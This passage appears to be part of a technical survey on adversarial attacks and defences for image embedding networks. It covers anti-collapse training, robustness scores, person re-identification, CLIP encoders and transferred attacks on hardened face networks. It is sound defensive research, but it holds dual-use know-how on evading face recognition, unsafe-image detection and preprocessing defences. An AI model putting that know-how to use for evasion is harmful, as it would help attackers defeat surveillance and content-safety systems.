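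In 2021, Zhou and colleagues identified two flaws in the method, both caused by displacing images in arbitrary directions. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the network wrongly places a positive at a distance of 0.9 from the query and a negative at 0.5. The clean loss is 0.6, so the network should learn from this triplet. If the displacements happen to bring the positive to 0.6 and push the negative to 1.0, the loss drops to zero and the training step does not correct the mistake.

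The other flaw is that a displaced query may land among images of a different item. The loss then pulls the positive towards that item, and may pull it somewhere else at the next step. This slows training and reduces accuracy on clean images.

### Pulling a positive and a negative together

Zhou and colleagues' replacement, anti-collapse training, uses perturbations with a definite direction:

1. The developer takes a triplet and leaves the query unaltered.
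2. The developer alters the positive and the negative together to bring their embeddings as close to each other as possible.
3. The developer computes the triplet loss on the clean query and the two altered images, and updates the network to separate them again.

In the example above, the attack might bring both images to a distance of 0.7. The loss is then 0.2, so the network still learns from the triplet. An easy triplet with distances of 0.4 and 1.1 also gets a loss of 0.2 if the attack brings both images to 0.75. If the network is robust enough that the attack moves them only to 0.6 and 0.9, the loss is zero because they are still in the right order and the gap between them exceeds the 0.2 margin.

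When the two embeddings coincide, the loss equals the margin. A collapsed network has the same loss, so collapsing no longer lowers it. The clean query also gives the updates a stable reference point, since the positive always moves towards the query's actual position.

### The Empirical Robustness Score

Zhou and colleagues defined the Empirical Robustness Score to compare defences. It combines nine white-box attacks, one of which they measure in two ways. They convert each of the ten results to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is more robust, and average them. For example, when an attack tries to move a candidate up the ranking, the score is twice the candidate's normalized rank after the attack, so a candidate that stays at 50% scores 100. When an attack tries to move a candidate down, the score is 100 minus its normalized rank.

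The table shows the calculation for Stanford Online Products with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Measured after the attack | Ordinary network | Anti-collapse training | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a candidate by altering it | Normalized rank | 0.1% | 24.1% | 48.2 |
| Lower a candidate by altering it | Normalized rank | 99.3% | 10.5% | 89.5 |
| Raise a candidate by altering the query | Normalized rank | 0.2% | 22.7% | 45.4 |
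| Lower a candidate by altering the query | Normalized rank | 99.1% | 9.4% | 90.6 |
| Match a random target image | Cosine similarity | 0.845 | 0.253 | 74.7 |
| Displace the query | Distance moved | 1.685 | 0.532 | 73.4 |
| Displace the query | Recall@1 | 0.0% | 21.2% | 21.2 |
| Mis-rank the whole gallery | Recall@1 | 0.0% | 21.6% | 21.6 |
| Pull the query to the nearest wrong image | Recall@1 | 6.3% | 27.8% | 27.8 |
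| Push the first result down the list | Share still in the top four | 0.0% | 15.3% | 15.3 |

The average score is 50.8, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary network, but this is not the percentage of attacks that fail. The score for lowering a candidate is high, at 89.5, yet the attack still moves the product to around 6,300th place, where users are no more likely to see it than in last place. Adversarial training makes it much harder to raise a product to the first page, but an attacker can still easily ruin a search. Recall@1 is 47.5% on clean images and about half that under attack.

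Panum and colleagues report a far better result on the same product photographs, 53.6%, but against a weaker attack, with a perturbation budget about a third as large and 5 steps instead of 32.

The score also needs to be read alongside clean accuracy, because a useless network can score quite well. A network that gave every image the same embedding, with ties broken at random, would score about 40 by the formula, because no attack could raise a candidate or displace a query. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments on CUB, a network with embedding-shifted training scored 20.6 although its clean recall@1 was only 6.3%. Its embeddings moved by just 0.013 under attack, and altered queries had a cosine similarity of 1.000 to random targets, so it had probably nearly collapsed to a single embedding. The anti-collapse network trained on similarly chosen triplets scored 12.6.

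Zhou and colleagues argue that simple white-box attacks are enough for testing, because a perturbation that has to work on an unknown network or on many images at once is harder to find. This is reasonable if the white-box attacks are close to the strongest possible. But a white-box attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, perhaps because the network's gradients point in unhelpful directions. A perturbation computed on another network could then succeed. Zhou and colleagues left transfer to well-defended networks for future work.

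### Where the improvement comes from

Zhou and colleagues report that anti-collapse training raises the score by 60% to 540% over embedding-shifted training. The next table gives the scores, with clean recall@1 in brackets. The middle method differs from embedding-shifted training only in that the query stays unaltered.

| Dataset | No defence | Embedding-shifted | Embedding-shifted, clean query | Anti-collapse |
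|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13.3 (99.0%) | 40.5 (98.3%) | 71.9 (98.8%) | 78.6 (98.6%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.5 (87.6%) | 36.4 (78.6%) | 56.9 (79.8%) | 67.7 (79.4%) |
| CUB | 3.8 (53.9%) | 5.3 (8.5%) | 26.6 (13.6%) | 33.9 (27.5%) |
| CARS | 3.6 (62.5%) | 7.3 (30.7%) | 26.1 (31.9%) | 38.6 (43.4%) |
| Stanford Online Products | 4.0 (62.9%) | 31.7 (46.0%) | 47.2 (47.2%) | 50.8 (47.5%) |

The 540% improvement comes from CUB, where the older method, embedding-shifted training, had nearly failed. The network it trained was barely more robust than an undefended one and found the right species for only 8.5% of clean queries. The 60% improvement comes from the product photographs, where embedding-shifted training worked reasonably well.

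Leaving the query unaltered accounts for 60% to 82% of the gain in score, depending on the dataset. Much of the older method's weakness therefore came from altering the query, which moved the reference point. Pulling the positive and negative together adds the rest of the gain, and on CUB and CARS it also gives much better clean accuracy. The anti-collapse network on CUB still has only about half the clean recall@1 of the ordinary network.

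Zhou and colleagues also tested a direct penalty on displacement, similar to Panum and colleagues'. On Fashion-MNIST, it limited the largest displacement to 0.022, compared with 0.450 for anti-collapse training, but its overall score was lower, at 59.0. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the network reduced displacement by shrinking the whole embedding space.

After an attack, queries had an average cosine similarity of 0.964 to random targets, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.27. An embedding that can move only 0.022 must have started within about 0.29 of its target, whereas perpendicular embeddings are 1.41 apart. If all embeddings are that close together, a tiny displacement can still reorder the results. Low displacement is therefore evidence of robustness only if it is small relative to the distances between different items.

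### How hard the triplets should be

A triplet's hardness is the query's distance to the positive minus its distance to the negative, d(q, p) − d(q, n). It ranges from −2 for the easiest possible triplet to 2 for the hardest. Adversarial training adapted directly from classifiers pushes hardness towards 2, embedding-shifted training does not control it, and anti-collapse training pushes it towards zero.

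The developer can also control hardness by choosing which triplets to start from. On CUB, anti-collapse training scored 33.9 with random triplets, 39.4 with "semi-hard" triplets, and 12.6 with a sampling method that often picks very distant negatives. In a semi-hard triplet, the negative is farther from the query than the positive is, but by less than the margin. Zhou and colleagues explain that the attack can easily bring a semi-hard pair together, so the network trains more on separating them.

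However, more adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images. Semi-hard triplets reduced clean recall@1 from 27.5% to 20.3%. Soft-hard sampling gave 39.4% clean recall@1 but a robustness score of only 24.2.

Training with weaker perturbations favors clean accuracy over robustness. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the 32-step training attack with a single step, clean recall@1 on the product photographs rose from 47.5% to 53.6%, and the robustness score fell from 50.8 to 40.5. On CUB, embedding-shifted training with single-step perturbations gave no protection. Increasing the margin in anti-collapse training at first raised the Fashion-MNIST score slightly, from 67.7 to 68.7, but a margin of 1.0 reduced it to 61.3.

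### A defence for re-identification

Many re-identification networks have a classification layer during training, so developers can apply the adversarial training used for classifiers without relying on triplets alone. This works fairly well. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) compares its own method with this approach.

The paper argues that some of the robustness ends up in the final classification layer, which engineers discard before deployment. To test this, the researchers adversarially trained a ResNet50 classifier on CIFAR-10, froze everything except that layer, and retrained it on clean images. Accuracy under attack fell from 53.1% to 50.2%. This small drop supports the claim, but most of the robustness stayed in the layers that a search system would keep.

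The paper's defence adds four things to training on perturbations that change distances:

- A diffusion model generates extra images of people who have few photographs or who appear mostly on one camera.
- The developer varies the perturbation strength at random and slightly softens the identity labels. Each perturbation starts with a budget of 5/255, and the developer then rescales it to between 0.3 and 1.05 times its original size. A small part of the label goes to the person towards whom the attack pulled the image.
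- A second network tries to tell the embeddings of clean and altered images apart, and the main network learns to make them indistinguishable.
- The developer splits each batch, takes a trial training step on one part and tests the result on the other, so that the network learns changes that also help with people outside the first part.

The table gives mAP for a ResNet50 on Market-1501 under white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255. DAS is an earlier defence that varies the attack strength during training.

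| Training | Clean | Self-Metric Attack | Furthest-Negative Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bouniot and colleagues' adversarial training | 69.7 | 22.9 | 8.6 |
| DAS | 69.8 | 32.1 | 12.7 |
| Classifier recipe | 64.2 | 36.3 | 26.2 |
| Distance perturbations only | 67.2 | 45.4 | 28.4 |
| Full defence | 68.5 | 50.1 | 32.0 |

Under the Furthest-Negative Attack, the full defence beats DAS by 19.3 points, but the four additions contribute only 3.6 of them. The rest comes from the researchers' baseline, which uses the same basic idea as Bouniot and colleagues' training but scores more than three times as high as theirs. The researchers copied the results for DAS and for Bouniot and colleagues from the DAS paper, so differences in training set-up probably explain much of the gap. For example, halving the batch size alone, from 64 images to 32, raised the baseline's score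 from 28.4 to 30.7.

The additions seem to help consistently. The full defence beat the baseline at every batch size, on a larger ResNet and on a different architecture. Training with it took 546 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 329 for the baseline and 21 without any defence.

The defence was much weaker on new cameras. On DukeMTMC images, the attack reduced the mAP of the network trained on Market-1501 from 19.1 to 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the baseline under attack. The loss of clean accuracy also varied between datasets. On MSMT17, the defence cut clean mAP from 48.1 to 23.4, and the attack reduced it further to 10.6. Results on Market-1501 may therefore overstate how well the defence would work on a larger and more varied camera network.

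### Keeping a large encoder close to its original

Adversarial training can avoid triplets entirely if a good embedding network already exists. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, start from CLIP's image encoder and keep a frozen copy of it. With φ₀ for the frozen copy and φ for the network in training, the developer minimizes

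max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + r)‖²,

where the maximum is over all perturbations r within the budget. The network learns to give an altered image the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. This loss, called FARE, comes from earlier work on making CLIP robust and needs no labels.

FARE avoids both problems with triplets. The loss for each image doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Each image also has its own fixed target embedding, so a network that collapsed or shrank its embedding space would have a high loss.

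Croce and colleagues adversarially trained the encoder on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and tested it in a retrieval system that detects pornographic images. The system compares a query with a gallery of 1,500 images (500 each of safe, unsafe and borderline pictures) and gives it the label of its nearest neighbour. The attacker has the encoder's weights but not the gallery, and perturbs an unsafe query within a budget of 8/255 to move its embedding towards those of 16 safe images from outside the gallery.

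| Encoder | Unsafe images detected, clean | Unsafe images detected, attacked | Safe images recognized, clean | Safe images recognized, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| CLIP trained with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| CLIP trained with class labels | 79.0% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% |

For the safe images, the attack is reversed to make them look unsafe. FARE gave strong protection with almost no loss of clean accuracy, even though the test budget was twice the training budget. Training with ImageNet class labels reduced clean accuracy much more, probably because it changed the original embeddings more.

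This task is easier than finding one product among thousands, because any neighbour with the right label counts as correct. Croce and colleagues also ran a stricter test on photographs of Oxford and Paris landmarks, using a displacement attack with a budget of 4/255. The mAP of ordinary CLIP fell almost to zero. The encoder trained with FARE kept a much higher mAP under attack but lost a little accuracy on clean queries.

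Adversarial training improved clean accuracy at judging image similarity. In choosing which of two images was more similar to a reference image, ordinary CLIP matched human judgments in 87.2% of cases, and the FARE version matched them in 90.6%. Under attack, the figures were 0.0% and 74.3%. Croce and colleagues suggest that training against faint perturbations makes a network rely more on shapes and meaningful content, as people do. Accuracy on ImageNet classification still fell, so the benefit is specific to judging similarity.

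They also checked whether misleading gradients had caused the white-box attacks on these similarity judgements to fail. Large enough perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, extra attack steps made little difference, and a black-box attack that uses no gradients did no better than the white-box ones. Misleading gradients are therefore unlikely to explain the robustness measured on that task.

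## Whether hardened embedding models resist perturbations made on other models

Developers usually test an adversarially trained (hardened) model with white-box attacks, but an outside attacker would normally have to make the perturbation on another network. Neither good nor poor white-box robustness is enough to tell whether a model will resist such perturbations.

### Why the two can differ

A model's white-box score is a lower bound on its score under transfer only if the white-box attack found the most damaging perturbation within its budget. Misleading gradients can prevent the attack from finding it. The bound also doesn't cover changes the test didn't include, such as a larger budget or a printed patch.

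A hardened model can also score far higher under transferred perturbations than under an attack that uses its own weights. When an attacker has the weights of a re-identification network trained with Bouniot and colleagues' defence, the Furthest-Negative Attack lowers its mAP from 69.7 to 8.6 at a budget of 8/255. Bian and colleagues attacked a network with the same defence at the same budget, but made their perturbations on other networks, and its mAP fell only from 69.6 to 40.3. The clean scores are so close that the two networks are probably the same or nearly the same.

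A network can resist transferred attacks without adversarial training. The same attack lowered the undefended vision transformer PAT from 78.4 to 40.5, level with the hardened network. An attacker with PAT's weights could presumably do much more damage, as with other undefended networks.

There is still a reason to expect hardening to help against transferred perturbations. Zhou and colleagues, whose 2020 defence trains a network on displaced images, looked at the weights of the hardened network. If a filter in the first layer has weights w, a perturbation r changes its output by w·r. For k weights with an average size of h, the largest possible change is

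εkh,

which occurs when every pixel change has the full size ε and the same sign as its weight. With 25 weights averaging 0.2 and a budget of 0.3, the limit is 1.5. Halving the weights halves the limit to 0.75. In the hardened network, the first-layer weights were closer to zero than in the ordinary one. The constants added to the filter outputs also tended to be negative, which makes it harder for a small change to switch a unit on.

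This limit holds for any perturbation within the budget, whichever network produced it. However, it covers only the first layer, so later layers could amplify the smaller changes.

### Handwritten digits

The cleanest comparison comes from the same 2020 paper. Zhou and colleagues trained two copies of their small MNIST network with their defence, in addition to the three ordinary copies, and tested candidates perturbed on each of the five copies against the others. The white-box results match those for a perturbation budget of 0.3.

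Candidate images perturbed using one ordinary copy of the model rose from 50% of the way down the ranking to between 22.6% and 27.9% on the other ordinary copies, but only to between 44.5% and 45.3% on a hardened copy. In a gallery of 10,000 images, they would reach about 2,500th place on the ordinary copies and about 4,500th on the hardened one, so the defence removed roughly four-fifths of the movement. Results were similar for perturbations meant to lower a candidate, where images starting at about 2% fell to between 9.4% and 13.5% on ordinary copies, but only to between 3.2% and 3.4% on the hardened one.

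All five networks had the same architecture and training images, and the defence hardly affects clean accuracy on MNIST, so the difference must come almost entirely from the adversarial training. But handwritten digits are much easier to tell apart than products or people, and the same defence was much weaker on product photographs in white-box tests.

### Pedestrian images

Bian and colleagues tested four transferred attacks on the hardened re-identification network and on two defences that process the image before the network receives it. One is JPEG compression at a rate of 60%, and the other is randomization, which alters the image at random. The table gives mAP and, in brackets, the share of the clean score that remained. The undefended network is BOT, which they used for the JPEG test.

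| Attack | Undefended BOT | Adversarially trained | Randomization | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 69.6 | 84.6 | 83.8 |
| MetaAttack | 26.3 (31%) | 67.1 (96%) | 67.8 (80%) | 57.9 (69%) |
| Mis-Ranking | 46.3 (54%) | 56.1 (81%) | 43.3 (51%) | 51.2 (61%) |
| MUAP | 42.9 (50%) | 53.6 (77%) | 48.5 (57%) | 57.4 (68%) |
| Bian and colleagues' full attack | 24.3 (28%) | 40.3 (58%) | 26.3 (31%) | 31.8 (38%) |

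The hardened network kept a larger share of its mAP than BOT under every attack. Under the strongest attack, it kept 58%, compared with 28% for BOT. The paper reports an mDR of 59.0% for this attack over the three defences, but the attack removed 42% of the hardened network's mAP and 69% of the mAP with randomization.

Adversarial training explains only part of the gap between the hardened network and BOT. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* lists a clean mAP of 78.5 for an undefended ResNet50, compared with 69.7 after Bouniot and colleagues' training. By that measure, the defence accounts for about 9 of the 16 points of difference in clean mAP. Other differences in design or training must account for the rest, and they could affect transfer too. A fairer test would compare the same re-identification network trained with and without the defence,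 as Zhou and colleagues did for digits.

The result also depends heavily on the attack. MetaAttack and the attack by Bian and colleagues did almost the same damage to BOT, but MetaAttack barely affected the hardened network. A developer who tested only MetaAttack would conclude that adversarial training had nearly solved the problem. Some of the difference may come from the number of surrogates, since Bian and colleagues used three for their own attack and apparently only one for each of the others.

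Whether either defense is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. Under the strongest attack, the hardened network scored 16.0 points higher than BOT, but on clean queries it scored 15.8 points lower. Its average score would therefore be higher than BOT's only if more than about half of all queries were altered. JPEG compression lowered BOT's score by 1.6 points on clean queries and raised it by 7.5 under attack, so it would improve the average once about 18% of queries were altered. An operator looking for a few people who are likely to evade the system might reasonably care more about the attacked queries than the average.

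### Compression and randomization

JPEG compression takes little compute and helped against some attacks more than others. It raised BOT's mAP from 26.3 to 57.9 under MetaAttack, but only from 24.3 to 31.8 under Bian and colleagues' attack. Randomization was even less consistent. It worked well against MetaAttack, raised mAP by only 2 points against the strongest attack, and slightly lowered it against Mis-Ranking.

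It is hard to predict which perturbations will survive compression. JPEG compression recovered 14.5 points of mAP against MUAP, about twice as many as against Bian and colleagues' attack, even though MUAP penalizes rough perturbations and smoother ones might be expected to survive well. Compression also removed much of MetaAttack's effect, although MetaAttack changed images the most of the four attacks, as measured by structural similarity. Bian and colleagues' generator is trained with parts of its perturbation randomly deleted, which may make the perturbation less dependent on details that compression destroys, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

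Simple image processing appears to protect mainly against attackers who lack the network's weights. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense* reports white-box results for bit squeezing, which reduces the number of brightness levels, and median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. With both applied, mAP fell from 77.2 to 7.0 under the Self-Metric Attack and to 1.3 under the Furthest-Negative Attack. In Bian and colleagues' JPEG test, mAP never fell below 31.8, though the filters and attacks were different.

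The paper's own defence should resist transferred perturbations better than Bouniot and colleagues' does. It kept an mAP of 32.0 under the white-box Furthest-Negative Attack, and if that attack is close to the worst case, a transferred perturbation within the same budget shouldn't push mAP much lower. The paper gives its black-box results in a supplement and concludes that the defence is also robust to black-box attacks.

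### Impersonation on hardened face networks

Zhou, Ling and colleagues trained hardened versions of FaceNet, MobileFace, IRSE50 and IR152 with MTER, an adversarial training method for face recognition. They then attacked the hardened models with perturbations made on the ordinary versions, using a budget of 10/255. The next table gives impersonation rates on LFW, averaged over the twelve pairings in which the surrogate and the attacked network have different architectures. BPFA, their addition, makes the surrogate resist the attack. SSA is an attack that randomly changes the image's frequency content at each step.

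| Attack | Undefended | Undefended, with BPFA | Hardened | Hardened, with BPFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.5% | 33.3% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Random dropping | 29.8% | 35.8% | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Random transformations | 41.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| SSA | 40.9% | 45.8% | 11.5% | 14.2% |

Attacks without BPFA succeeded a fifth to a third as often after hardening. Adding BPFA still raised the success rate, but even the best combination in the table succeeded only 17% of the time.

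An attacker who knows the architecture succeeds considerably more often. When the surrogate was the ordinary version of the attacked network, random transformations succeeded 35% of the time on average, and 40% with BPFA. The rate on the surrogate itself was 100%. Adversarial training therefore changes a network enough to stop most of these perturbations, but the hardened version still shares some weaknesses with the ordinary one.

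Hardening showed no benefit for one pairing on LFW. With random transformations, perturbations made on FaceNet worked 17.2% of the time on the ordinary IR152 and 17.8% on the hardened one. On CelebA-HQ, hardening reduced the rate for the same pairing from 21.0% to 14.5%.

### Dodging on hardened face networks

For dodging, Zhou, Ling and colleagues used only FaceNet as the surrogate, with their combination of momentum, random transformations and dropping.

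| Attacked network | Undefended | Undefended, with BPFA | Hardened | Hardened, with BPFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100% (white-box) | 100% (white-box) | 89.2% | 93.3% |
| MobileFace | 45.8% | 51.6% | 7.5% | 12.9% |
| IRSE50 | 29.2% | 40.1% | 12.2% | 24.7% |
| IR152 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 48.5% | 70.4% |

The defence worked well on MobileFace, less well on IRSE50 and hardly at all on FaceNet, whose ordinary version the attacker had. On IR152, adversarial training made dodging (avoiding recognition) easier.

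A stricter match threshold on the hardened version could produce a result like this, because it makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. The paper doesn't give the thresholds or the clean accuracy of the hardened networks, so we can't tell how much the threshold affects the IR152 result.

Adversarial training must have made the transferred perturbations less effective on MobileFace and IRSE50, because dodging and impersonation both became harder on these networks, and no single change of threshold could cause that. With FaceNet as the surrogate and with random transformations, impersonation fell from 18.2% to 10.1% on MobileFace and from 30.7% to 15.5% on IRSE50.

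### Attackers who expect a defence

All the transferred attacks on hardened pedestrian and face networks were made on unhardened surrogates. An attacker who suspects adversarial training could harden the surrogate too. Code for some defences, including *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense*, is public, so this might take little more than computing time.

Zhou and colleagues' 2020 experiment on digits did include hardened surrogates. The table compares attacks on one hardened network, except that the white-box figure for raising a candidate in the bottom row comes from the other hardened copy.

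| Surrogate | Candidate raised from 50% | Candidate lowered from 2.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.5–45.3% | 3.2–3.4% |
| Another hardened network | 39.6% | 4.9% |
| The attacked network (white-box) | 30.3% | 7.0% |

Perturbations made on an ordinary surrogate moved the hardened target's embeddings about a quarter as far as a white-box attack did, while those made on a hardened surrogate moved them more than half as far. Tests that use only ordinary surrogates may therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is. However, the hardened surrogate and the target had the same architecture, training images and defence, so a real attacker would probably gain less from hardening the surrogate.

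Against ordinary networks, the same hardened surrogate did worse than ordinary surrogates, raising candidates only to about 37%, compared with 22.6% to 27.9%. An attacker who doesn't know whether a system is hardened might do best to compute one perturbation against both kinds of network.

The same objection applies to image processing. An attacker who expects JPEG compression could approximate it at every step of the attack and keep only the changes that survive. An attacker who expects randomization could average the gradient over many random versions of the image. Bian and colleagues describe neither kind of attack.

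Related experiments suggest that preparing for a defense helps the attacker. Allowing for unknown cropping or resizing strengthened Croft and colleagues' face attacks and some of Tolias and colleagues' retrieval attacks. The mAP of 31.8 with JPEG compression therefore probably overestimates how well a system would perform against an attacker who knows about the compression. With randomization, even an attacker who had not prepared for it reduced mAP to 26.3.
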